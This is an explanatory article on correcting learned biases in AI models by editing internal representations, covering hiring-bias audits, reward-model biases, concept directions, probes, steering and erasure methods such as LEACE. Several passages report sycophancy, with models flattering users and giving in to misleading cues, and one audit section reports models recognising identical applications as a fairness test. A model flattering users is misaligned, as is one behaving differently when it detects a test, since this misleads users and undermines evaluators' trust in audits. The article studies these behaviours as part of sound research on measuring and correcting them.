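# Correcting learned biases in AI models by changing their internal representations

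## Learned biases and the ways to correct them

An AI model has a learned bias when training on examples has made its outputs depend systematically on something that should not affect them. For example, a résumé screener has a learned bias if changing only the applicant's name changes its answer. Developers can't remove the bias by deleting a line of code, because nobody wrote it into the program as a rule. They have usually dealt with such biases by retraining the model on better data, collecting people's judgements of its answers, or adding instructions to its input. A more direct approach is to find the numbers inside the model that carry the bias and change them.

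Hiring offers clear examples of unequal treatment between groups. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes an Amazon résumé ranker, whose bias became public in 2018, that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can show similar gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of applications for real US job postings, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced the White-named applicant 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured the Black-named applicant, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. The direction of a bias can evidently change between model generations, so a correction fitted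 to one model could increase the bias in its successor.

In image classifiers, the bias is often a shortcut. In the Waterbirds benchmark, a model must tell landbirds from waterbirds after training on pictures that show most landbirds on land and most waterbirds on water. The model can do well in training by using the background and ignoring the bird. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used 2,066 training pictures in which the background always matched the bird. After ordinary training, their model classified only 51.6% of pictures correctly in the group where it did worst.

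Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to flatter users and agree with what they believe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

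Reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, also have biases. Developers use their scores to train chatbots, so chatbots can pick up these biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers so that one feature changed and the rest stayed roughly constant. The models they tested favoured the version laid out as a list in 89.5% of pairs. The training data showed a weaker preference for lists. Where only one of two answers had a list-like structure, human annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time.

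That last case is less clear-cut because people do like lists. Of the five features in the study, reward models disagreed least with human majorities on structure (about 15% of the time, compared with more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness). The definition of a learned bias includes the word "should", so somebody has to decide how much a list should count. Developers can also overcorrect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that an older reward model overrated long answers to maths problems, but that newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against wordiness, marked long answers down so far that short wrong answers could outscore them.

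### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The list a layer computes for an input is called the input's activation at that layer. In the image model that Fel and colleagues used, an activation at the final layer has 384 numbers, so one can think of it as a point in a 384-dimensional space.

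Suppose a résumé screener has a layer that computes just two numbers, *e* and *g*, where *e* rises with relevant experience. A certain résumé gives the activation (4, 3) under a man's name and (4, 1) under a woman's, so changing the name changes *g* but not *e*. If the same thing happens for other résumés, gender has a concept direction in this layer, (0, 1). Suppose the screener then computes its score as *e* + 0.5*g* and invites everyone who scores at least 5 to an interview. The résumé scores 5.5 under the man's name and 4.5 under the woman's, so it gets an interview only under the man's name.

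Real models are messier, but many concepts behave roughly like this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts from a well-known pattern in the vectors (lists of numbers) that language models assign to words. "King" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single gender vector separates the male word from the female one in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If a concept has a direction, a simple classifier (a probe) can read the concept from the activations, and adding a vector to the activations can change it.

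The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weaker claim that some features are directions is safe but of little help in fixing a particular bias, since evidence for one concept, layer or model does not carry over to another. Whether a concept appears linear also depends heavily on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Similarly, some researchers have studied gender as the difference between "king" and "queen", others as the bias in sentences about a nurse, and a direction that captures gendered vocabulary may miss the stereotype. Lee and colleagues add that the mathematical arguments for linearity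 cover only the last layer, whereas probes and interventions for features such as sentiment tend to work best in the middle layers. A researcher who uses a direction to correct a bias is therefore making a working assumption that has to be tested in the model being corrected.

### Encoding, reliance and expression

A model encodes a concept if its activations contain information about it, and relies on the concept if changing it would change the output. Fel and colleagues build their work on this difference. If the toy screener keeps the activations (4, 3) and (4, 1) but its score is *e* alone, both résumés score 4. *g* still distinguishes the two applicants' genders perfectly, but gender no longer affects the decision.

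A score of this simple kind can be written as *w·z* + *b*, where *z* is the activation. It is independent of the concept exactly when *w·v* = 0, where *v* is the concept direction. In the biased screener, *w* is (1, 0.5) and *w·v* is 0.5; in the corrected one, *w* is (1, 0) and *w·v* is 0. Most models put many nonlinear layers between an activation and the output, so researchers instead estimate how much the output changes when the activation moves along *v*.

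Expression is separate from reliance, and means how much of a concept appears in the model's output or activations. A screener that also writes a summary of each applicant might use "she" throughout and still score fairly, or it might never mention gender but base its scores on it. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside reader can see that a text mentions gender, but cannot tell from the text whether the score depended on it. Their clearest example of the difference between relying on a concept and expressing it is refusal. A chatbot that turns down a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm, but should express none of it.

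Removing all gender information from the activations would stop the screener from using it, but would also make the screener get pronouns wrong and break a legitimate rule that needs the information. Removing only the screener's reliance on gender is a narrower goal, and often harder to verify.

### Four routes to a correction

The most familiar way to correct a learned bias is to retrain the model on changed data. Developers alter the examples until the unwanted cue no longer predicts the right answer, then train the model further. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for reward models by adding pairs in which the wordy, jargon-laden or flattering version counts as the worse answer. The models' average rate of disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The main requirement is a supply of examples in which the cue doesn't match the label. The training set in the fully confounded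 version of Waterbirds contains none, so someone would have to make or collect them.

Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the judged pairs without a separate reward model. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to stereotypes. For example, after a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the better answer is a continuation describing a young woman, and the worse answer is one describing an older white man.

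The judgements may themselves contain the bias. Participants in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternative. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

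Cleaning up the preference data alone may also leave most of the sycophancy in place, because models can learn it earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example questions with ideal answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These are fairly small models with published training recipes, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's account of a product that learned from live feedback.

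Prompting means adding an instruction to the input, such as a warning about a certain stereotype. It requires no labelled data or access to the weights, and it takes effect from the next request. To reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Prompting adds some computing to every request, and its effect depends on the surrounding text. When Xu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite each question to remove bias before answering, its share of unbiased answers rose from 52% to 96% on short questions, but only from 77% to 79% in long conversations. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a similar weakness in a hiring audit with realistic job details.

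The remaining approach is to change the representation. This means estimating the concept direction, then removing it or shifting activations along it while the model runs, or adjusting the weights so that the output stops depending on it. This approach requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only reach a closed model over the internet cannot use it. It may need little data. For example, Fel and colleagues estimated their background direction from 64 birds, each shown on land and on water, without labels for the type of bird. Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' biases about length and hedging by deleting directions, without retraining, but the same method did not work on sycophancy.

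| Route | Data and labels | Computing | Weights needed? | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on changed data | Examples that break the unwanted link, with correct labels | A training run | Yes | When the new weights go into service |
| Preference training | Judgements of which answer is better | A training run; for RLHF also a reward model | Yes | When the new weights go into service |
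| Prompting | A written instruction | A little more at every request | No | At the next request |
| Changing the representation | A modest set of examples with and without the concept | Little, unless training writes the change into the weights | Yes | At the next input, or after that training |

How much time the direct route saves in practice depends on how long it takes to find the right direction and check the result.

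### Measuring a bias

Question sets are the easiest way to measure bias. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, includes one about which of two people sharing an office is productive, a person who jogs after work or a person who uses a wheelchair. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that one cannot tell, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the jogger. Xu and colleagues score a model by the share of its answers that are not stereotyped, counting both "cannot tell" and the anti-stereotypical choice as unbiased. A model that always made the anti-stereotypical choice, here the wheelchair user, would therefore get a perfect score. A correction that raises this score may thus have overcorrected the model rather than made it fair.

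StereoSet pairs stereotypical continuations of a sentence with anti-stereotypical ones, and bias is usually measured by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each. Xu and colleagues object that users see a model's answers, not its probabilities, and they use StereoSet only for training.

Sycophancy scores can depend as much on the test as on the model. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on the finished version of SmolLM3, a small open model. It gave up a correct answer under pushback in 42.6% of cases, scored 74.5% on a test of flattering advice, and sided with the user's stated opinion in 91.7% of cases. Each test measures a different habit, so a developer who reports only one result has not measured the others.

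Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the groups in a test set, is useful for detecting shortcuts. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, since each kind of bird can appear on either background. If a classifier looks only at the background and 95% of the test pictures show the typical pairing, its average accuracy is 95%, but its accuracy for waterbirds on land is zero. Worst-group accuracy is calculated from fewer pictures than the average. The balanced test set of Fel and colleagues has 128 pictures in each group, so a single picture changes a group's accuracy by 0.8 points.

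All of these tests measure outputs. Researchers who work on representations may instead check whether a probe can still detect the concept, but this measures whether the model encodes the concept, while the harm comes from the model relying on it. Fel and colleagues trained their Waterbirds model with several penalties on its use of the background, and worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. The original probe still detected the background almost perfectly under some penalties, while its accuracy fell towards chance under others. Behaviour improved in both cases, so the probe's results would have been a poor guide to it. A probe's failure to detect the concept does not prove that the correction worked either, because the information may survive in a form that later layers can read but the probe cannot.

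The most direct test of whether a model relies on a group attribute is to compare its responses to two inputs that differ only in that attribute, but the results can depend heavily on the test's design. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with names as the only demographic signal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved an application's position by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they found. When all four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. Ties under those conditions are weak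 evidence of how the same model would treat applicants who differ in ordinary ways. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on bundles of varied applications that hid the comparison, and added artificial disparities to their data to test what the audit could detect. It reliably detected the larger ones, but not ones as small as the effects in dispute.

How small a gap an audit can detect is mostly a question of how many pairs it uses. Suppose the toy screener favours group A (men's names) in 6% of matched pairs and group B (women's names) in 4%, and treats both applicants alike in the other 90%. The gap is 2 percentage points. Writing *a* and *b* for the two shares and *n* for the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is

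1.96 × √[(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*].

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to 4. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such pairs, gives 3.61, just short of the usual threshold of 3.84. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, so with 4,000 pairs it shrinks to about 1 point, and there is no reasonable doubt that the gap is real.

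GPT-3.5-turbo is a real case of nearly the same size. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs, of which 953 favoured the White-named applicant and 443 the Black-named one. That gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

The same arithmetic applies to any claim to have fixed the problem. If a correction reduces the screener's measured gap to 0.5 points, on 1,000 pairs with about as many split decisions as before, the plausible range is about −1.5 to 2.5 points, which includes both zero and the original gap of 2. Reducing the margin of error to half a point would take about 15,000 pairs. Until someone runs them, the developer can claim only that any remaining gap in favour of group A is probably below 2.5 points.

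## Finding the direction that carries a bias

An audit can show that a screener treats men's and women's names differently, but not which part of its activations carries the difference. To find out, researchers collect inputs that differ in the suspected concept, record the activations, choose a layer and estimate a concept direction there. They then change activations along that direction and check whether the outputs change. Without this causal test, they can't rule out that the model encodes the concept but does not rely on it.

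### From examples to a direction

The best inputs are matched pairs, such as the same résumé under two names or the same bird on two backgrounds. Each layer of a language model computes an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), but researchers often keep only the activation for the last token, which the model uses to predict what comes next. They usually estimate a direction at every layer and keep the layer whose direction works best on examples they set aside.

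In the toy screener's layer from the first example, one number depended only on gender. Real layers rarely separate attributes this way, so consider an earlier layer of the same screener, in which both numbers depend on both gender and experience. The developers run a set of résumés through the screener twice, once with men's names and once with women's. The average activation is (2, 3) under the men's names and (0.8, 1.4) under the women's. The difference of means is (1.2, 1.6), which has length √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. Dividing by the length gives the unit direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

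An activation's position along *u* is its projection, 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The two means project to 3.6 and 1.6, so changing the name moves a résumé's activation by 2 along *u* on average. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to *u*. Both means project to −0.2 on it, so changing the name makes no difference along this direction on average. Suppose this is the direction for experience.

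### Detecting a concept and changing it

The weights of a linear probe trained to tell the two sets of names apart also give a direction, which may differ from *u*. Suppose page layout also affects the first number, so that within each group the two numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1. If the data are bell-shaped, the best linear probe weights each number by its difference in means divided by its variance, which gives (1.2/4, 1.6/1) = (0.3, 1.6). This direction is 26 degrees away from *u*. The probe classifies about 80% of résumés correctly, compared with about 76% for a cut-off halfway between the means along *u*.

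So the probe would be worse than *u* for correcting the bias, even though it is the better detector. It gives the first number little weight because that number is noisy, even though gender affects it. If the developers removed each activation's component along the probe's direction, the group means would still differ by about 0.87 in the first number, down from 1.2. Removing the component along *u* would close the gap in both numbers.

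*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses simulated activations to demonstrate the problem. In the simulation, a concept moves points along one axis and an unrelated factor adds noise. The probe's weights tilted away from the concept's axis, which reduced the noise in its output. An estimate of how the activations vary with the label matched the axis exactly. With two groups, this estimate has the same direction as the difference of means. Probe directions also depend on the random seed and on how strongly training penalises large weights, particularly when data are scarce. On the Waterbirds dataset, Fel and colleagues likewise found that the difference of means was better than the probes they tried at reducing the model's reliance on the background.

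The difference of means has a different weakness. It includes anything else that varies with the concept. Suppose the developers skip the name swap and compare real applications from men and women, and the men in the sample have one unit more experience on average. That adds (0.8, −0.6) to the difference, which becomes (2, 1) and points 27 degrees away from *u*. A correction along this direction would change how the screener represents experience as well as gender, and the calculation would not reveal the error. Matched pairs avoid the problem as long as the swap changes only the concept. That is hard to guarantee with names, since a first name can also suggest an applicant's age, class or ethnicity.

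### Sparse autoencoders and recursive feature machines

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

*z* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here the *d*s are the dictionary vectors, *b* is a constant vector, and most of the weights *a* are zero for any one input. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, and people work out what it stands for by looking at the inputs that give it a large weight. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way. When its researchers strengthened the feature, the bridge kept coming up in the Claude model's answers.

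Training the dictionary needs no labels and produces many candidate directions at once. Finding a direction for a concept chosen in advance is harder, and *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) calls this the primary challenge for such methods. For example, the dictionary may have no single feature for gender, or may split it among several.

Their own method, a later version of which appeared in *Science* in 2026, uses labelled examples to train a recursive feature machine. The machine first fits a nonlinear classifier based on an activation's distances from the labelled ones. It then computes the classifier's gradient at each example, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would change the prediction most. It averages the outer product of each gradient with itself to get a matrix that shows which directions matter most. The machine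 uses this matrix to redefine distance, so that differences along the important directions count for more, and fits the classifier again. After several rounds, the matrix's leading eigenvector (the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive) serves as the concept direction.

The method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, and they don't have to be paired. Its advantage over ordinary probes depends on the task. Beaglehole and colleagues tested it on detecting hallucinations, answers in which a model makes things up. Using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy was 91.6%, slightly below the 92.8% of a logistic regression probe. When they applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general, the method scored 82.0%, a linear regression probe 78.6% and a logistic probe 71.0%. They also report steering models towards some concepts where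 earlier contrastive methods had failed. None of these detection scores concern social bias. The direction that matters most to a classifier may also differ from the direction of change, for the same reason that a probe's direction does.

| Method | Labels | What the direction represents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Examples with and without the concept, ideally in matched pairs | The average change in activations | Includes anything correlated with the concept |
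| Linear probe | Labelled examples | The best linear separation of the groups | Can differ from the direction of change; unstable with little data |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but people must interpret the features | One of many recurring components of activations | May have no single feature for the concept |
| Recursive feature machine | Labelled examples, as few as 64 | What a nonlinear classifier is most sensitive to | Shares the probe's focus on detection |

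Principal components analysis is another option. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, but does not show which end of that direction corresponds to which label. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) determines this by checking how positions along the direction correlate with the labels.

### Directions for sycophancy and misleading cues

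Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, carried out the whole procedure on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They studied both the base version of each model, which has only learned to predict text, and the instruct version, which its developers trained further to follow instructions. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, without reasoning first. Each question was asked with and without a misleading cue. The seven kinds of cue were a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer, an irrelevant fact pointing to one, worked examples with wrong answers, two kinds of worked examples with an accidental pattern, and a fake earlier turn in which the model had chosen a wrong answer.

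Gupta and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got right in the plain version. They counted a case as flipped if the cue made the model switch to the wrong answer, and as resisted if the model kept the right answer. The bias direction was the average activation in flipped cases minus the average in resisted cases. Both groups contain the cue, so the direction should capture giving in to the cue and not just its presence. The method needs examples of both outcomes, and OLMo-2's instruct model gave in to the fake earlier turn about 99% of the time, which left too few resisted cases to test a direction for that bias.

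To test whether a direction generalised, the researchers estimated it from all but one of the question sets and used it to predict flips in the remaining set. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped case lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen resisted case, with 0.5 expected from guessing. The average for instruct models ranged from 0.69 for Mistral to 0.82 for Qwen, and the estimated direction beat random directions in all 116 tests. The signal was strongest between 55% and 74% of the way through the layers. Because some answer letters were more common than others, the direction might have represented a letter instead of a bias. Balancing the letters changed each model's average score by at most 0.041, so letter frequency was not the main explanation.

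For the causal test, they subtracted a multiple of the direction from the last token's activation at every layer. They tried seven multiples and, for each model, chose the one that corrected the most flipped answers while preserving at least 90% of the resisted ones.

| Instruct model | Flipped answers corrected | Resisted answers kept | Corrections compared with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
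| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 4.3 times as many |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 9.9 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 13 times |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 8.9 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 31 times |

The comparison with a random direction is good evidence that these directions affect the answers, but the method is a weak repair, since about 80% or more of the flipped answers stayed wrong. It can also spoil nearly as many answers as it corrects. Qwen had 3,677 flipped cases and 11,906 resisted ones, and applying the average rates to these totals gives roughly 740 answers corrected and 620 spoiled. For Gemma, the estimates are about 760 corrected and 260 spoiled. A stronger push on Llama corrected 29.2% of flipped answers but did not meet the 90% condition. Steering also spoiled some answers to the plain versions of the questions, which contain no cue. The models had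 originally answered these correctly, and 94–98% of the answers stayed correct.

Whether one direction can correct several biases depends on the model. On Qwen, four of the biases had similar directions, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.85 (a cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles). On Llama, the cosines between the same four directions averaged only 0.07. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer both pull the model toward a particular letter, yet the directions for these two biases had a cosine of −0.25 on Llama.

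These angles predicted the effects of steering poorly. On Llama, steering with the direction for a different bias still corrected 21.9% of flipped answers, compared with 29.2% for the bias's own direction and 0.8% for a random one. On Qwen, whose directions were much more alike, the figures were 13.3%, 18.5% and 4.4%. To find out whether correcting one bias will affect another, a developer therefore has to test it.

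The directions depend heavily on the training that turns a base model into an instruct model. Four of the five base models had at most 4% as many flipped cases as their instruct versions, and their activations gave directions almost unrelated to the instruct models' (cosines of 0.04 to 0.10). The fifth, Qwen's, had more flipped cases than its instruct version. For OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues also checked the intermediate training stages. The share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during supervised fine-tuning, which fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of that stage. The directions after fine-tuning already had an average cosine of 0.83 with those of the finished model. A direction estimated at that point may therefore still be useful after later training, but one from the base model probably won't be.

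An important limitation is that the models answered with a single letter. In a pilot in which they reasoned before answering, the directions were much weaker and mostly unrelated to the ones above. Many current models reason first, so these directions and the correction rates may not carry over to them.

### Gender and race without labelled sentences

Multiple-choice questions have correct answers, which makes it easy to sort a model's responses. For gender and race, someone would normally have to label the examples. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used the model's own predictions instead. They gave eight chat models sentences describing people and asked which gender each sentence indicated. For each sentence *x* they computed a disparity score,

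*s* = *P*(female words) − *P*(male words),

where *P* is the probability that the model's next word comes from each list. Sentences scoring above 0.05 formed a female group, those below −0.05 a male group, and the rest a neutral group. Cyberey and colleagues subtracted the average neutral activation from the others, then averaged each gendered group, giving more weight to sentences with more extreme scores. They scaled both averages to length one and subtracted the male from the female. Nobody has to label a sentence, but the researchers still choose the concept, the word lists and the question.

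They kept the layer where an activation's position along the direction most reliably had the same sign as *s*. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 25 of 32, while Gupta and colleagues found the strongest signal for misleading cues at layer 17. So a layer that is good for one bias may be bad for another, even in the same model.

Cyberey and colleagues then removed each activation's component along the direction and measured the typical size of *s* on new sentences. Before the removal, it was between 0.49 and 0.65. Removing their direction reduced it more than removing the ordinary difference of means in six models, equally in one and slightly less in one. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, it fell from 0.65 to 0.02 with their direction and to 0.08 with the difference of means. In Llama-3.1-8B, their direction reduced it only from 0.65 to 0.32, although positions along the direction had a correlation of 0.98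 with *s* before the removal. A direction that predicts an output almost perfectly may therefore account for only part of what produces it.

A low score on this test doesn't show that a model is fair, because about half of the sentences kept their original wording, which usually included gendered terms that a model should recognise. Tests on other tasks are more informative. With the component removed, Qwen-1.8B most often filled a blank with a gender-neutral pronoun, and gave "he" and "she" similar probabilities. When asked what a named person does at work, it answered "nurse" or "doctor" at more similar rates for men's and women's names. The names alone had placed activations at different points along the direction, which suggests that the method could help detect bias in prompts that never mention gender.

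The direction for race was found using sentences in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. After the same correction, two models asked for the writer's most likely race gave Black and White similar probabilities. In a hiring audit, however, the cue is usually a name on a résumé written in standard English, so a developer would have to check that a direction found from dialect also works there.

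### Biases with several directions, or no name

Some biases do not follow a single direction. Researchers can check for this by estimating the direction separately on several datasets and comparing the results. On Llama, Gupta and colleagues found that directions estimated from different question sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 for the bias from the user's suggestion, but only 0.22 for one of the biases based on an accidental pattern in worked examples. Averaging directions that differ this much is unlikely to produce one that suits any of the datasets well.

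Researchers can instead estimate several directions and treat the space they span as the concept. A recursive feature machine can supply these directions because its matrix has more than one eigenvector. If the concept follows a curve, a linear probe may still detect it, but Fel and colleagues note that changing it can require a nonlinear intervention. Cyberey and colleagues also point out that a model may look fair when gender and race are considered separately, yet treat a group defined by both, such as Black women, unfairly.

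Removing more directions also raises the risk of removing something useful. In the toy screener, where activations have only two numbers, removing two independent directions would delete the whole activation, including the information about experience. In a layer with hundreds or thousands of numbers, many directions would remain, but each one removed may still overlap with information useful to the task.

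All methods that use labels depend on somebody already suspecting the bias. Someone who inherits a finished model may have neither its training data nor any group labels. A sparse autoencoder can help because it learns its features without a list of known biases. Fel and colleagues used one to automate the search for shortcuts in a chest X-ray classifier. They then used Mechanistic Shaping, their method for training against unwanted concepts, to raise the classifier's worst-group accuracy about as high as the test allowed.

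Deciding whether a feature is a shortcut still requires knowledge of the task. For example, a chest drain in an X-ray is evidence that the patient has had a collapsed lung. But doctors insert the drain after diagnosing the problem, so a classifier that relies on it could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

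## Erasing the direction

Once researchers have a concept direction, they can delete each activation's component along it. This is the simplest form of erasure, which means changing activations so that a given class of probes can no longer recover a concept from them. Erasure methods have improved a great deal since 2016, but a model's decisions can stay biased even when no linear probe can recover the concept.

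### Orthogonal projection

For an activation *x* and a concept direction *u* of length one, the orthogonal projection is

*x*′ = *x* − (*x·u*)*u*.

The projection moves the activation to position zero along *u*. In the earlier layer of the toy screener, *u* is (0.6, 0.8). A résumé with activation (3, 2) has position 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 along *u*, and the projection changes its activation to (3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72). Its position along the experience direction, (0.8, −0.6), is 1.2 both before and after. The average activations under men's and women's names, (2, 3) and (0.8, 1.4), both become (−0.16, 0.12), so changing the name no longer changes the average.

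The projection moved this activation by 3.4, although changing the name moves an activation by only 2 on average. The projection's shift is larger because zero isn't neutral for gender in this layer. The averages along *u* are 3.6 for men's names and 1.6 for women's, so the projection moves a typical résumé from either group well below both. The later layers learned from activations around those averages and may respond in unexpected ways when the value along *u* is zero.

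### From word vectors to R-LACE

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues pioneered this approach in 2016, in *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* They worked on word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. They took the differences between the vectors of paired words such as "she" and "he", used principal components analysis to find the directions these differences share, and removed the word vectors' components along those directions.

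The method can leave much of the bias in place. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) tested it on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Beforehand, a linear classifier could perfectly separate male-biased words from female-biased ones. Removing between one and ten principal components did not significantly change its accuracy.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and others published in 2020, starts from a probe instead of word pairs. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction of its weights, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until the classifiers can no longer predict the concept. But because a probe's direction can differ from the direction of change, each round may remove only part of the difference between the groups. In the toy screener, the first round would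 leave the 0.87 gap in the first number, and the second would close it only by deleting the whole activation.

Ravfogel's later method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), looks for the projection that hurts the best possible linear classifier most:

min over *θ*, max over *P*, of Σ ℓ(*y*ₙ, *θ·Px*ₙ).

Here *x*ₙ is the activation for example *n*, *y*ₙ is its concept label, *θ* is the classifier's weights, ℓ is its loss, and *P* is a projection that deletes a chosen number of directions. Training alternates between adjusting *θ* to lower the loss and adjusting *P* to raise it. Projections are hard to search over directly, so R-LACE searches the smallest convex set that contains them. Linear regression has an exact solution, which confirms the problem with INLP. The best direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the label, which for two groups points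 along the difference between the group means, whereas INLP's first round removes the direction of the regression weights.

Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two methods on Bias in Bios, about 400,000 short web biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They took the activations from the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, erased gender from them, and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. R-LACE reduced a linear gender probe's accuracy from 99.3% to chance by deleting one direction, and profession accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. After one round of INLP, the probe was still 99.0% accurate. INLP needed about 100 rounds to reduce it to chance, and profession accuracy fell by 7.2 points.

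### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, replaced the search with a formula. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) changes an activation *x* to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

- *μ* is the average activation over all examples.
- *W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If Σ is their covariance matrix, *W* is the pseudoinverse of Σ^½.
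- *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*, and reverses the whitening.
- *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept. These are the columns of *W*Σ*ₓ*ᵤ, where Σ*ₓ*ᵤ holds the covariance of each number in the activation with each concept label.

LEACE subtracts the average activation from the given activation, whitens the difference, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

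For two groups, some algebra reduces this to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − [*w·*(*x* − *μ*) / *w·u*] *u*,

where *u* is the difference of means and *w* is the weights of the best linear probe. The difference of means sets the direction of the move and the probe sets its size. In the toy screener, *w* is (0.3, 1.6), and with equal numbers of men's and women's names *μ* is (1.4, 2.2). For the résumé at (3, 2), *w·*(*x* − *μ*) is 0.16 and *w·u* is 1.46, so LEACE moves the activation by just 0.11, to (2.93, 1.91). The first number is well above average, but page layout makes it noisy, so it is weak evidence of gender. The second is close to average. Over all résumés, the mean squared move is 2.4, compared with 9.8 for the plain projection. Most of this saving comes from measuring positions from the average rather than from zero.

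Belrose and colleagues prove two things about the formula. First, after erasure, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (the usual training losses are convex). This is true exactly when every group has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, under a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average activation. If the groups share one average, the classifier makes the same prediction for all of them at that point, and always guessing that prediction does at least as well as using the classifier.

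The second result is that no other affine edit (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) achieves this with a smaller mean squared change to the activations. For two groups, projection along the difference of means already gives the same protection, so LEACE's advantage there is the smaller edit. Both results apply to a fixed set of activations, and a network that is still being trained can get around the edit.

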